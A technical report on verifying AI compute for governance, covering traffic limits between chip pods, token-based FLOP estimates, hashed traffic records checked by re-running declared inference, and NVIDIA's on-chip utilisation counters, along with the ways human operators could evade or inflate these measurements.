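Estimating compute from traffic requires a reliable number of FLOPs per byte, which low-communication training makes very hard to establish. A limit on traffic is instead meant to make large training runs so slow that nobody would attempt them, though it leaves the amount of computing unknown.

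The idea goes back to the Fixed Set proposal, which Kulp and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), they wanted to prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer". The manufacturer would connect the chips in a fixed group, or pod, through fast links and allow only slow links outside the pod.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how the chips could enforce this. Each chip would be authorised to connect only to others in its pod, and would stop working if it detected an unauthorised change. This would make failed chips awkward to replace. Alternatively, each chip could have a cryptographic identity and an adjustable cap on how many others it can connect to. Only a regulator or another trusted body could raise the cap.

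Both versions are vulnerable if an operator can tamper with a few chips. Those chips could carry averaged gradients between pods, so the operator would not need to tamper with the rest.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapts the idea to chips already in use. Special network equipment would limit the traffic, and inspectors and security cameras would monitor that equipment for tampering. Scher later supervised the prototype.

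The example uses Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s, each large enough to train one copy of the model. Sending 16-bit gradients every 6.2 seconds requires 131 GB/s in each direction. Meta's actual formats needed about three times as much. For inference, a measured rate of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs is scaled up to 40,000 on 128. At 17 bits per token, this requires 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than training.

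These two pods would perform similar amounts of arithmetic. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, the inference pod averages about 250 TFLOP/s per GPU, compared with 400 TFLOP/s in Meta's training run. A limit that separates them by traffic is therefore a very poor guide to how many FLOPs either one performs.

Scher and Thiergart then consider an operator who synchronises 100 times less often and compresses the gradients 100-fold. Training would still need 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s), which would still allow inference but would slow this kind of training about a hundredfold.

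Newer methods may have reduced that margin. If an operator could combine 500 local steps with Covenant-72B's compression, the requirement would fall from 131 GB/s to about 1.8 MB/s, and the same limit would slow training only about 14-fold. Multiplying the two savings is a rough method, as Scher and Thiergart say of their own calculation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a similar objection to Fixed Set and expects it to become less effective as distributed training improves.

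Pipeline parallelism between pods is a less promising way around the limit. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 125 KB/s would allow only 12.5 tokens per second, even for a model with a hidden width of 5,000, less than a third of Llama's. With 100-fold compression, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

Their limit would also make loading Llama 3.1 405B take 75 days. They suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, such as once every 48 hours. An operator could use those openings to synchronise a training run, but at Meta's training speed, a 48-hour gap would mean about 28,000 steps between synchronisations, compared with 500 in the prototype.

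The table compares the suggested limits with the limit in Lucid Computing's 2026 design, which is for larger models and newer chips. The limit per GPU is the pod's limit divided by the number of GPUs in the pod.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in a group | 128 H100s | 2 A100s | 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack |
| Limit for the group | 125 KB/s | 1 MB/s | 125 MB/s |
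| Limit for each GPU | about 1 KB/s | 500 KB/s | 1.7 MB/s |
| Basis | calculation | four-GPU test | calculation |

The prototype's limit is about 500 times looser per GPU than the one Scher and Thiergart suggest. At 1 MB/s, the ordinary training run's 10 TB would take 116 days to send, so the limit would effectively stop it. The DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take 28 hours, which an operator might accept even though it is about 20 times as long as the ordinary run's traffic took without a limit.

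### Lucid Computing's design

Besides limiting each rack's traffic, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes sending every inference request to a randomly chosen rack and preventing racks from communicating directly. The company claims that with these measures, an operator would need at least 350 times as long, or 350 times as many GPUs, to train a model ten times the size of today's largest.

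The estimate assumes a model with 60 trillion parameters, which needs 480 TB of memory during training. A rack has about 30 TB, including the memory attached to its CPUs, so the operator must spread the model over 16 racks in a pipeline. At full speed, each rack would receive about 11.8 GB/s from its neighbours, which is 94 times the limit.

Random routing increases the slowdown to about 1,500-fold, because only one transfer in 16 reaches a rack with the right part of the model. If the operator can compress the transfers by a factor of four, the slowdown falls to about 370-fold, and the company bases its claim on this figure.

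The design depends on controlling which racks each router serves. If an operator could put all the racks holding the same part of the model behind one router, every transfer would reach a suitable rack and the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to supervise the assignment of racks to routers and periodically change it at random. An AI research tool produced the estimates, and the company had not yet built the system or tried to attack it when it published the design.

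Models that fit in one rack are a larger gap. Lucid Computing assumes 8 bytes per parameter, so a model with 1.5 trillion parameters needs 12 TB, which fits in a rack's high-bandwidth memory. The company excludes such models from its claim, although it expects the limits to prevent racks from training one together efficiently. DiLoCo may make such joint training efficient despite the limits.

Each rack could train its own copy of the model and send out only the changes. Random routing would not interfere with the replies, because every rack needs the same average of the changes. Uncompressed 16-bit changes would take 6.7 hours to send at 125 MB/s, but less than three minutes with Covenant-72B's compression. It is uncertain whether that compression would work on a model this large.

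### Training that needs little outside traffic

Limits on traffic between pods do not affect training that stays inside one pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this among the weaknesses of their mechanism. Smaller pods restrict such training more, but they make inference on large models less efficient.

Other training methods may need little traffic even when they use many pods. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from those that score well, so much of the computing is inference. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) trains only a small number of added weights, which leaves fewer gradients to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method. Scher and Thiergart warn that traffic limits could also lose much of their effect if most of the computing for training shifts to generating synthetic data.

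The four-GPU test also does not show how production systems would behave. Companies often spread inference for one model over dozens of GPUs in several servers, which have to exchange intermediate results. A verifier would need to limit traffic at the boundary of the whole group, because a limit between servers within the group could block legitimate work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test experimental workloads or uses outside AI, such as weather simulation.

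Enforcement is even weaker in the prototype because the monitoring program runs on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". The program did not cover every network connection, and an operator could time bursts of traffic to fall between its readings, taken every 15 seconds, at least until the bursts triggered the hourly alert. A hard limit would not depend on when readings are taken, but the verifier would have to control the equipment that enforces it and ensure that no other connection leaves the pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage to block hidden radio links, since even a 5G phone could be fast enough for distributed training.

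## Serving a language model and re-running its declared work

A limit on outside traffic can separate training from inference, but an operator who only serves users still performs an enormous number of FLOPs. Traffic is more promising for estimating FLOPs here than in most workloads, because much of it is the text that the model processes. If a verifier can count the tokens that enter and leave a pod, they can estimate the FLOPs by multiplying that count by the operations per token.

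### Operations per token

Serving needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter per token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses this rule to estimate the compute behind a stream of requests. A model with *N* active parameters that processes *T* tokens, counting both prompt and answer, uses about 2*NT* FLOPs.

Inside the computer, a token is just a number that picks out one entry in the model's vocabulary, and it takes up roughly 2 bytes. If every token crosses the pod's boundary once, the traffic is 2*T* bytes, so

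FLOPs per outside byte = 2*NT*/2*T* = *N*.

With DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, each outside byte corresponds to about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. That is nearly 8 million times the ratio in the Llama 3 405B training run, but the two ratios apply to different boundaries. If eight GPUs served Llama 3 405B with tensor parallelism, a monitor on each GPU's own links would count one byte for about every 3,500 FLOPs.

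Because the ratio at the pod's edge is so high, small amounts of other data cause large errors. An H100 running DeepSeek-V3 at its BF16 peak would process only 27 KB of tokens per second. If a verifier mistook an unrelated 1 MB file for tokens, the estimate would rise by 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 37 seconds of work at that peak.

Real services also use far more than 2 bytes per token. Chat services often send an answer one token at a time, and the formatting around each token takes about 200 bytes, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the average request in late 2025 had about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens. At 4 bytes per prompt token and 200 bytes per answer token, that request moves about 142 KB, which lowers the ratio to 3.1 × 10⁹ FLOPs per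 byte. If the server sent the whole answer at once as plain text, the request would move 24 KB and the ratio would be about six times as high, even though the arithmetic is the same. The verifier therefore has to count tokens, which means reading the traffic or knowing exactly how the service formats it.

### Where the token count goes wrong

Even a perfect token count can give a poor estimate of FLOPs. The average OpenRouter request has 6,000 visible tokens, which implies 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs on a model with 37 billion active parameters. The table compares that estimate with the true number in four hypothetical cases.

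| What the server does | True FLOPs | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses stored results for 90% of the prompt | 8.4 × 10¹³ | 5.3 times too high |
| Drafts 4 tokens at a time with a small model and keeps 2 | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6% too low |
| Generates 10,000 reasoning tokens that it never sends | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 62% too low |
| Runs a dense model with 405 billion parameters | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 91% too low |

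The first case is prompt caching. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, and the server can keep the attention keys and values it calculated for that text. The prompt still crosses the boundary in full, but the model processes only the new part.

The second is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts two of four guesses and adds a token of its own, it has processed five positions to produce three tokens. The rejected guesses count as hardware FLOPs but arguably not as model FLOPs. (The table leaves out the small model's own work.)

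Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem because it has no natural limit. A model can generate millions of tokens inside the pod and then send one word, so the visible tokens don't set an upper bound on the computation. They don't set a lower bound either, since a server could reply with stored answers and compute nothing.

The last row matters because the ratio is the number of active parameters. A verifier who doesn't know which model is running doesn't know the ratio, and the text going in and out looks much the same for different models.

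Long contexts add a further error, as they do in training, because the rule leaves out the attention scores. Cankaya estimates that once the context reaches about three times the hidden width, these scores take as much arithmetic as the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a model's weights. For a hidden width of 7,168, that is about 21,500 tokens. At that length, the rule would miss about 40% of the operations in a standard layer, although newer forms of attention reduce this share.

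### Recording the traffic and checking samples

A verifier could avoid most of these guesses by checking what the traffic contains. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would give the verifier hashes as evidence of all the traffic, without revealing any of it. A hash is a short number calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash.

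The scheme works as follows:

1. Every packet entering or leaving the data centre passes through the gateway. The gateway overwrites parts of the packet's header that could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one.
2. The gateway calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of the hashes. The operator recalculates them to make sure that the gateway is not leaking anything else. Both sides record when each hash arrived.
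4. The operator stores the original data, along with a list of the prompts and answers that went into each hash.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a protected facility, where the verifier cannot read them directly.
6. The facility runs the declared model on the prompts again, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. If the hashes match, the declared work explains the traffic.

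Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge to that hash, the operator has to supply both prompts, because the facility needs both answers to rebuild the 150 packets.

The header values in the first step must be random, and neither side can be allowed to choose them, because the choice could carry a message. So each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The verifier still has to trust its own hashing device and the facility's result, and be sure that the data centre has no other connection to the outside.

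Checking a random sample of the records is enough to catch widespread cheating. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of the records, however large the data centre is.

This formula limits the share of false records, which may differ from the share of false FLOPs because one request with a million reasoning tokens can involve more arithmetic than a hundred ordinary requests. To limit false FLOPs, the verifier would have to choose records in proportion to the operations the operator claims for them.

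### Limiting unexplained output

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, starts from the same kind of record but bounds how much information could leave the data centre without an explanation. In this scheme, all traffic passes through a device that records cryptographic commitments (which work like the hashes above) to the encrypted data. The verifier then chooses outputs at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well.

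If the permitted computation gives probability *q* to the token that the server sent, the unexplained information in that token is −log₂ *q* bits. A token that the computation predicts with certainty can't carry a secret message, and one with a probability of 93% leaves about 0.1 bits unexplained. If the operator could choose a token freely from a vocabulary of 150,000, it could carry about 17 bits.

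The proposal describes three ways to do the check without exposing confidential data. The operator could repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could repeat it inside one that the operator controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs.

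Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured how tight such a limit can be in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which aims to stop an attacker from smuggling a model's weights out inside its answers. According to MATS, the research programme where several of them worked, they cut the information an attacker could send from a 30-billion-parameter model to less than 0.5% of the maximum, with false alarms on 0.01% of honest tokens.

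Half a percent of 17 bits is a little under 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, could still leak about 40 megabits per second in the worst case. At that rate, an operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

None of this measures undeclared arithmetic. An operator could run an undeclared experiment for a month and use a single bit to report whether it worked. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that the verifier would need other evidence of how busy the chips were. Their scheme also doesn't limit hidden information coming in, so the operator could send instructions and data for undeclared work.

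### Getting the same answer twice

The 0.1 bits remain because a second run may not give exactly the same numbers as the first. Computers round each floating-point addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A GPU adds thousands of products in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it processes together (the batch size). A tiny difference can occasionally change which token the model chooses, so an operator can blame rounding for an answer that doesn't match.

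Cankaya argues that most of this variation is predictable. On several types of NVIDIA GPU, repeated runs gave identical results, bit for bit, when the GPU model, the software, the number format and the division of work among GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were certain programs for models with integer weights, which add partial results in whatever order they happen to finish. An operator who avoids such programs would need to record five things:

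- the GPU model
- the exact weights
- the way the GPUs divided the work
- the software versions
- the batch size in each forward pass

The verifier doesn't need the same type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs. It matched every intermediate value in the tested blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, including about 71 million values in an attention block at 4,000 tokens.

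*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that convert text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs gave identical values, but changing the batch size altered them by about one ten-millionth in 32-bit arithmetic, and by about one ten-thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU.

This sensitivity can help a verifier, because if an operator secretly adds requests to a declared batch, the rounding in the declared answers may change and reveal the larger batch. But Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave the same result. When the model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference. The average OpenRouter prompt is longer than that, so extra work done while the model reads the prompt might go undetected.

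Software that gives the same result for every batch size makes checking easier but removes this evidence. An early version reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports little overhead for the version it built for its V4 models. Integer arithmetic also avoids the rounding problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) obtained identical results on CPUs and GPUs, but compared its speed only with its own basic version, not with optimised floating-point software.

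Training is harder to repeat exactly because some common programs for the backward pass add results in an unpredictable order. Slower, fixed-order versions exist, and Cankaya, whose tests covered only inference, notes that leading developers already prefer them. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a randomly chosen stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

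### A FLOP count for declared work

Once the facility has confirmed the model and the tokens, it can calculate the FLOPs from the model's design, including those for the attention scores. It could also measure them with a software profiler or the chip's performance counters while it re-runs the work. Re-running the work removes errors from hidden reasoning and an undisclosed model, because the declared model has to produce the recorded answer from the recorded prompt.

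Re-running the declared work is more reliable for estimating model FLOPs than hardware FLOPs. The server may return the same answer whether it processes the whole prompt or reuses stored results, and draft tokens rejected during speculative decoding need not change that answer. An operator could therefore claim more arithmetic than the chips performed.

Baker and colleagues call this an inflated compute use attack. The operator might report the same work several times, submit a program containing useless calculations that the chips never ran, or declare a large model whose answers a smaller one could predict. The verifier could limit duplicate records, search the program for useless steps and require the operator to reproduce values from inside the model. Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations the hardest of the three to catch.

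They also distinguish two properties of a truthful record. It is *faithful* if running the declared program gives the declared result, and *unique* if nobody could practically have produced the record without running that program. Re-execution tests only faithfulness, so the verifier needs additional checks for uniqueness.

### Subtracting the declared work from capacity

Inflated claims are dangerous because a verifier may want to use the declared total to rule out other work. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that, after enough successful checks, the operator would have had no time or spare capacity left for anything else. This is accounting by exhaustion, and in its simplest form it gives an upper bound:

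undeclared FLOPs ≤ *P* × *t* − verified FLOPs,

where the verified FLOPs are operations that the chips really performed.

But serving uses only a small part of a chip's peak rate. At 2,000 tokens per second, an H100 running a model with 37 billion active parameters performs 148 TFLOP/s, or 15% of its BF16 peak. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the verified work would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs a day, and the bound would still allow another 7.3 × 10²⁴ a day. Unverified work at that rate would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs in about 33 hours.

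To get a useful answer, the verifier has to estimate how much of the peak rate an operator could achieve in practice. Baker and colleagues calculate the chip-hours that the declared work explains:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOPs / (peak FLOPs per hour × utilisation).

If 15% is the best possible utilisation for this model, the declared work accounts for every chip-hour. But if the operator has found a way to reach 20%, the same work needs only 75,000 of the GPUs. The other 25,000 could train a different model at 40% utilisation and reach 10²⁵ FLOPs in about 12 days. The verifier would miss this training run, even with a correct count of the declared FLOPs, because it underestimated the achievable utilisation by five percentage points.

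If the verifier instead assumes a higher utilisation, such as 20%, and an honest operator achieves only 15%, a quarter of the operator's chip-hours appear to be missing. Operators can have good reasons for low utilisation, such as keeping response times short or having fewer users at night. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

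They suggest calculating the best achievable rate from a detailed model of the chip and giving operators technical help to reach it. Verifiers could also compare physical measurements, such as power use over time, with what the declared work should produce. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that power readings don't remove the need for re-execution, because a meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran.

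In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a more detailed comparison, in which the verifier simulates how much memory, bandwidth and computing time the declared work needed and compares this with the chips' actual output. The verifier could also fill a machine's unused memory with random data and ask for random pieces of it back. If the data is all there, the machine has little room for a hidden model. Filling the fast memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, and Cankaya considers this check optional.

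### Costs and unsolved problems

Re-running a sample takes little compute. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for OpenRouter's daily traffic. Three server CPUs could do this in a day, or about 30 if reproducing a GPU's rounding makes the work ten times slower.

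Storage is the larger expense. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that sends each token separately. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, and the verifier up to 200 petabytes of hashes. They estimate that disks for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. They expect better formatting and compression to reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

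Hashing single tokens would also be insecure, because a verifier could calculate the hash of every possible token in advance and use the results to look up the token behind each hash. Combining at least ten tokens in a message, or about a hundred packets in a hash, would make this impractical.

The gateway does not exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100 gigabits per second. Other groups have built devices that clean up packet headers at that speed.

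**Encrypted traffic.** Re-execution requires the unencrypted text, although a byte count works on encrypted data. Cankaya and colleagues prefer to put the gateway just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. If the data is still encrypted when it reaches the gateway, the gateway can hash the encrypted version and the operator can store the keys for later checks. An operator who chooses the keys freely could hide messages in them, so the two sides might have to generate the keys together.

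Besides a model's answers, a data centre sends files, software updates and commands from engineers, which re-running the model cannot reproduce. In the system overview, Cankaya asks how much of this traffic an operator could realistically explain. Ordinary networking software may also divide the same answer into packets differently on a second run, so the operator would have to store the original packets or use software that always divides an answer the same way.

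Rival states are unlikely to trust the same computer to re-run the work. Cankaya suggests using at least three independent systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, which must agree before any result leaves the facility. Each system could use an untrusted GPU for the heavy computation, as long as the GPU never receives the answer it is supposed to reproduce.

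Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for such a facility, but they are still slow. One system takes 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. The pass needs about 5 × 10¹³ FLOPs, which the same GPU can perform in well under a second. These proofs also work with integers, and nobody has shown how to reproduce a GPU's exact floating-point rounding inside such a proof with a practical amount of computation.

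## NVIDIA's estimate from counters on the chip

Re-running an operator's declared work gives a FLOP count for that work only, while performance counters inside the chip register everything it executes. An H100 that spent a day multiplying by a matrix held in its memory would move only 17 GB over its links, but a counter on its tensor cores would register activity all day.

In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) use two on-chip readings to estimate utilisation, the U in C = N × t × P × U. In a review of a group of NVIDIA's own clusters, only about 20% of the workloads reported their MFU (model FLOPs utilisation). Those workloads averaged about 20% MFU, well below the 35–50% that they consider healthy. The researchers wanted a figure for the remaining workloads without changing anyone's code.

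### From busy cycles to FLOPs

Pedersen and colleagues call their estimate Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU):

OFU = tensor activity × (current clock ÷ maximum clock)

Tensor activity is the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are executing instructions. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a guide to the company's monitoring software, explains that a reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors are working constantly or that all of them are working a fifth of the time. The number of operations is the same either way.

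In a given number format, a busy multiprocessor performs a fixed number of FLOPs per cycle. The fraction of busy cycles is therefore roughly the chip's FLOPs per cycle divided by its maximum FLOPs per cycle. But the published peak is in FLOPs per second and assumes the maximum clock speed, and a chip lowers its clock when it gets too hot or draws too much power. Multiplying the fraction of busy cycles by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum corrects for this.

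The H100 has 132 multiprocessors, each of which can perform 4,096 FLOPs per cycle in a 16-bit format. Its tensor cores run at up to 1,830 MHz, which gives the published peak:

132 × 4,096 × 1,830 million = 989 TFLOP/s

During a long BF16 matrix product on an H100, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average clock speed of 1,352 MHz. Suppose another H100 runs at that speed for a day with a tensor activity of 50%. Its OFU is 0.50 × 1,352/1,830, or 36.9%. Multiplying that by the chip's peak throughput gives 365 TFLOP/s, or 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for the day. A verifier who ignored the clock speed would get 4.3 × 10¹⁹, which is 35% too high and outside the EU's 30% margin.

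The maximum clock in the formula must be that of the tensor cores. Other parts of the H100's multiprocessors can run at 1,980 MHz, and using that figure instead would lower the estimate by about 8%.

The chip averages tensor activity over each interval, but the clock reading is taken at a single moment, and in the H100 test it varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. To check how much this matters, Pedersen and colleagues ran matrix products for 50 minutes at a time on a GB200, from the generation after the H100. Even with one reading every 30 seconds, the 95% confidence interval was within 0.22 percentage points of the average. Sampling less often than every 30 seconds would add error, because the chip averages tensor activity over at most 30 seconds.

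### Tests on matrix products

The counter also records work on padding. A program divides the result of a matrix product into tiles of a fixed size, fills any incomplete tiles with zeros, and multiplies the zeros too. If a matrix has 4,100 rows and each tile covers 128 rows, the program needs 33 rows of tiles. These cover 4,224 rows, so the program does 3% more work than necessary. Some programs also group tiles into clusters and have to fill the last cluster if it is incomplete.

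For square matrices with at least 4,096 rows, Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added 2–3% on average when the size was a multiple of 128, and about 5% when it was random. The worst case was about 12%. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows, padding could add more than 50%, but large models rarely use matrices that small.

They then tested OFU on 500 matrix products of random sizes for each combination of chip and number format, running each product for five minutes. They calculated the true utilisation from the known matrix sizes and the running time. They also used a detailed profiler to count the FLOPs that the chip executed, and used this count to remove the padding from the estimate.

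The table gives the average error in percentage points of utilisation. TF32 is a reduced-precision version of the ordinary 32-bit format.

| | Average error | Average error after removing padding | Products within 2 points after removing padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.90 | 0.06 | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.58 | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200, 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.04 | 100% |
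| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200, 8-bit | 0.64 | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200, 4-bit | 1.21 | 1.15 | 95% |

The correction nearly eliminates the error on the H100 but makes little difference on the GB200 in most formats, where the corrected estimate is about one point too low. Pedersen and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of reading the counters 10,000 times a second.

Even without the correction, this estimate is far more accurate than anything a verifier can get from link traffic. In the earlier example of 16,000 H100s, the run crosses California's threshold at a utilisation of about 41%. An estimate accurate to within two percentage points would show whether the run crossed it, unless the estimate fell between 39% and 43%.

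The counter does not separate padding from useful work, so a verifier would need the matrix sizes or a profiler to subtract the padding. This would be necessary only if the law counts model FLOPs rather than hardware FLOPs.

### 608 training jobs

OFU is harder to check on real training jobs because nobody knows their true utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the MFU that the training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s. The jobs ran in August and September 2025 on 8 to 5,888 GPUs each, and came from 26 users in one research group.

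OFU and MFU had almost identical averages, 25.0% and 25.1%, but they agreed much less closely on individual jobs. Their correlation was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match to a straight line, and the two figures for a job differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average utilisation.

Part of the disagreement came from mistakes in the training software. The most striking was in a job that trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 288 GPUs. The software reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made the job look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but the counters showed 25.58%.

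Pedersen and colleagues traced the difference to an unusual feature of the model. Before sending a token to the experts, the model compressed the token's list of 2,048 numbers to 512, so the experts had much less arithmetic to do. The software counted FLOPs as if the experts worked on all 2,048 numbers, and so overstated the total about threefold. The corrected MFU was 18.45%.

OFU was now 39% higher than MFU. Padding and recomputation can both have this effect, because OFU includes them and MFU does not. A verifier's estimate of this job's model FLOPs from OFU would therefore still have fallen outside the EU's margin, but by much less than an estimate based on the original report.

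A second mistake affected models that mix several kinds of layer. The software counted every layer as if it consisted of attention and a dense block, and reported an MFU of 24.51% when the counters showed 15.56%. After a correction, it reported about 18% for runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs, within one percentage point of OFU.

These two mistakes affected 82 jobs. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.78, but OFU and MFU still differ by more than 10 percentage points in 16.7% of the jobs. At the average utilisation of 25%, a 10-point difference is a 40% error.

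MFU and OFU agreed more closely on larger jobs. In every group of jobs with 768 GPUs or more, the average difference was below 5 percentage points. For the nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs, MFU averaged 13.6% and differed from OFU by 1.5 points, or about 11% of the MFU. This is encouraging for a verifier, who cares most about the largest runs.

The mistakes also cast doubt on the other method in the EU's guidance, in which a provider adds up the operations that the model's architecture requires. The training software did the same calculation, and its developers got it wrong by a factor of three even though they had no reason to mislead anyone. A verifier with access to the counters could detect errors of that size.

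Some differences arise because the software and the counters don't count the same operations. In a job on 256 GB200s, the software reported 26% and the counters 34%. The software had left out the forward pass that the job repeated to save memory, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%.

### The same reading in different number formats

Utilisation is a fraction of the chip's peak rate, so converting it into FLOPs requires knowing that rate. The counter records a busy cycle the same way whether the tensor cores are multiplying 32-bit or 4-bit numbers. On a GB200, the peak is twice as high in BF16 as in TF32, four times as high in an 8-bit format, and eight times as high in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. At an OFU of 40%, a day's work could be 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in TF32 or 3.5 × 10²⁰ in NVFP4.

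Pedersen and colleagues followed one of NVIDIA's own training runs, in which a language model trained on 6,144 GB200s for 711 hours. The run normally used a mixture of BF16, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but the engineers sometimes switched to BF16 alone while looking for faults. FLOPs per second then stayed roughly the same, but OFU rose, because that rate was a larger share of the chip's lower BF16 peak. A verifier who looked only at OFU might have concluded that the chips were doing more work.

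For a mixture of formats, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak:

P_eff = ΣF_i / Σ(F_i/P_i)

Here F_i is the number of FLOPs in format *i*, and P_i is the peak rate for that format. Suppose a GB200 performs half its FLOPs in BF16, with a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, and half in NVFP4, with a peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s. The effective peak is 4,000 TFLOP/s, below the average of 6,250, because the BF16 half takes four times as long as the NVFP4 half.

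With this adjustment, OFU and the reported MFU agreed to within one percentage point on average. Pedersen and colleagues also averaged both figures over each of the run's 174 jobs, and the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.977. But they knew how many FLOPs the program performed in each format, which is what a verifier is trying to find out. For a verifier to make the same adjustment, the operator would have to declare at least the proportion of FLOPs in each format.

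More detailed counters could help check that declaration. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, which describes the readings its fleet-monitoring service collects, lists separate tensor-core counters for integers, half precision and double precision. It describes the half-precision counter as a measure of FP16 and BF16 work, and does not mention the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. Even a correct declaration may not match what the chip does, because Pedersen and colleagues found that NVIDIA's matrix library can run TF32 products largely on the 16-bit circuits.

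If a verifier has to assume the fastest format, the estimate for a BF16 run doubles on an H100 and quadruples on a GB200. The result is still a valid upper bound, and at an OFU of 40% it is 40% of the trivial bound for the same format.

### Arithmetic outside the tensor cores

OFU leaves out work done by the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units, which handle steps such as softmax and normalisation. This omission hardly matters for language models. Pedersen and colleagues cite a finding that matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the FLOPs in a transformer layer, the standard building block of these models.

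A different program could do all its arithmetic on the general-purpose units and have an OFU of zero. On an H100, these units can perform 256 32-bit FLOPs per cycle in each multiprocessor, a sixteenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit rate. At the highest clock speed, that is about 67 TFLOP/s for the chip, or 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs a day. A verifier who wants an upper bound on all 32-bit and tensor-core arithmetic can add this amount, which is about 7% of the BF16 peak.

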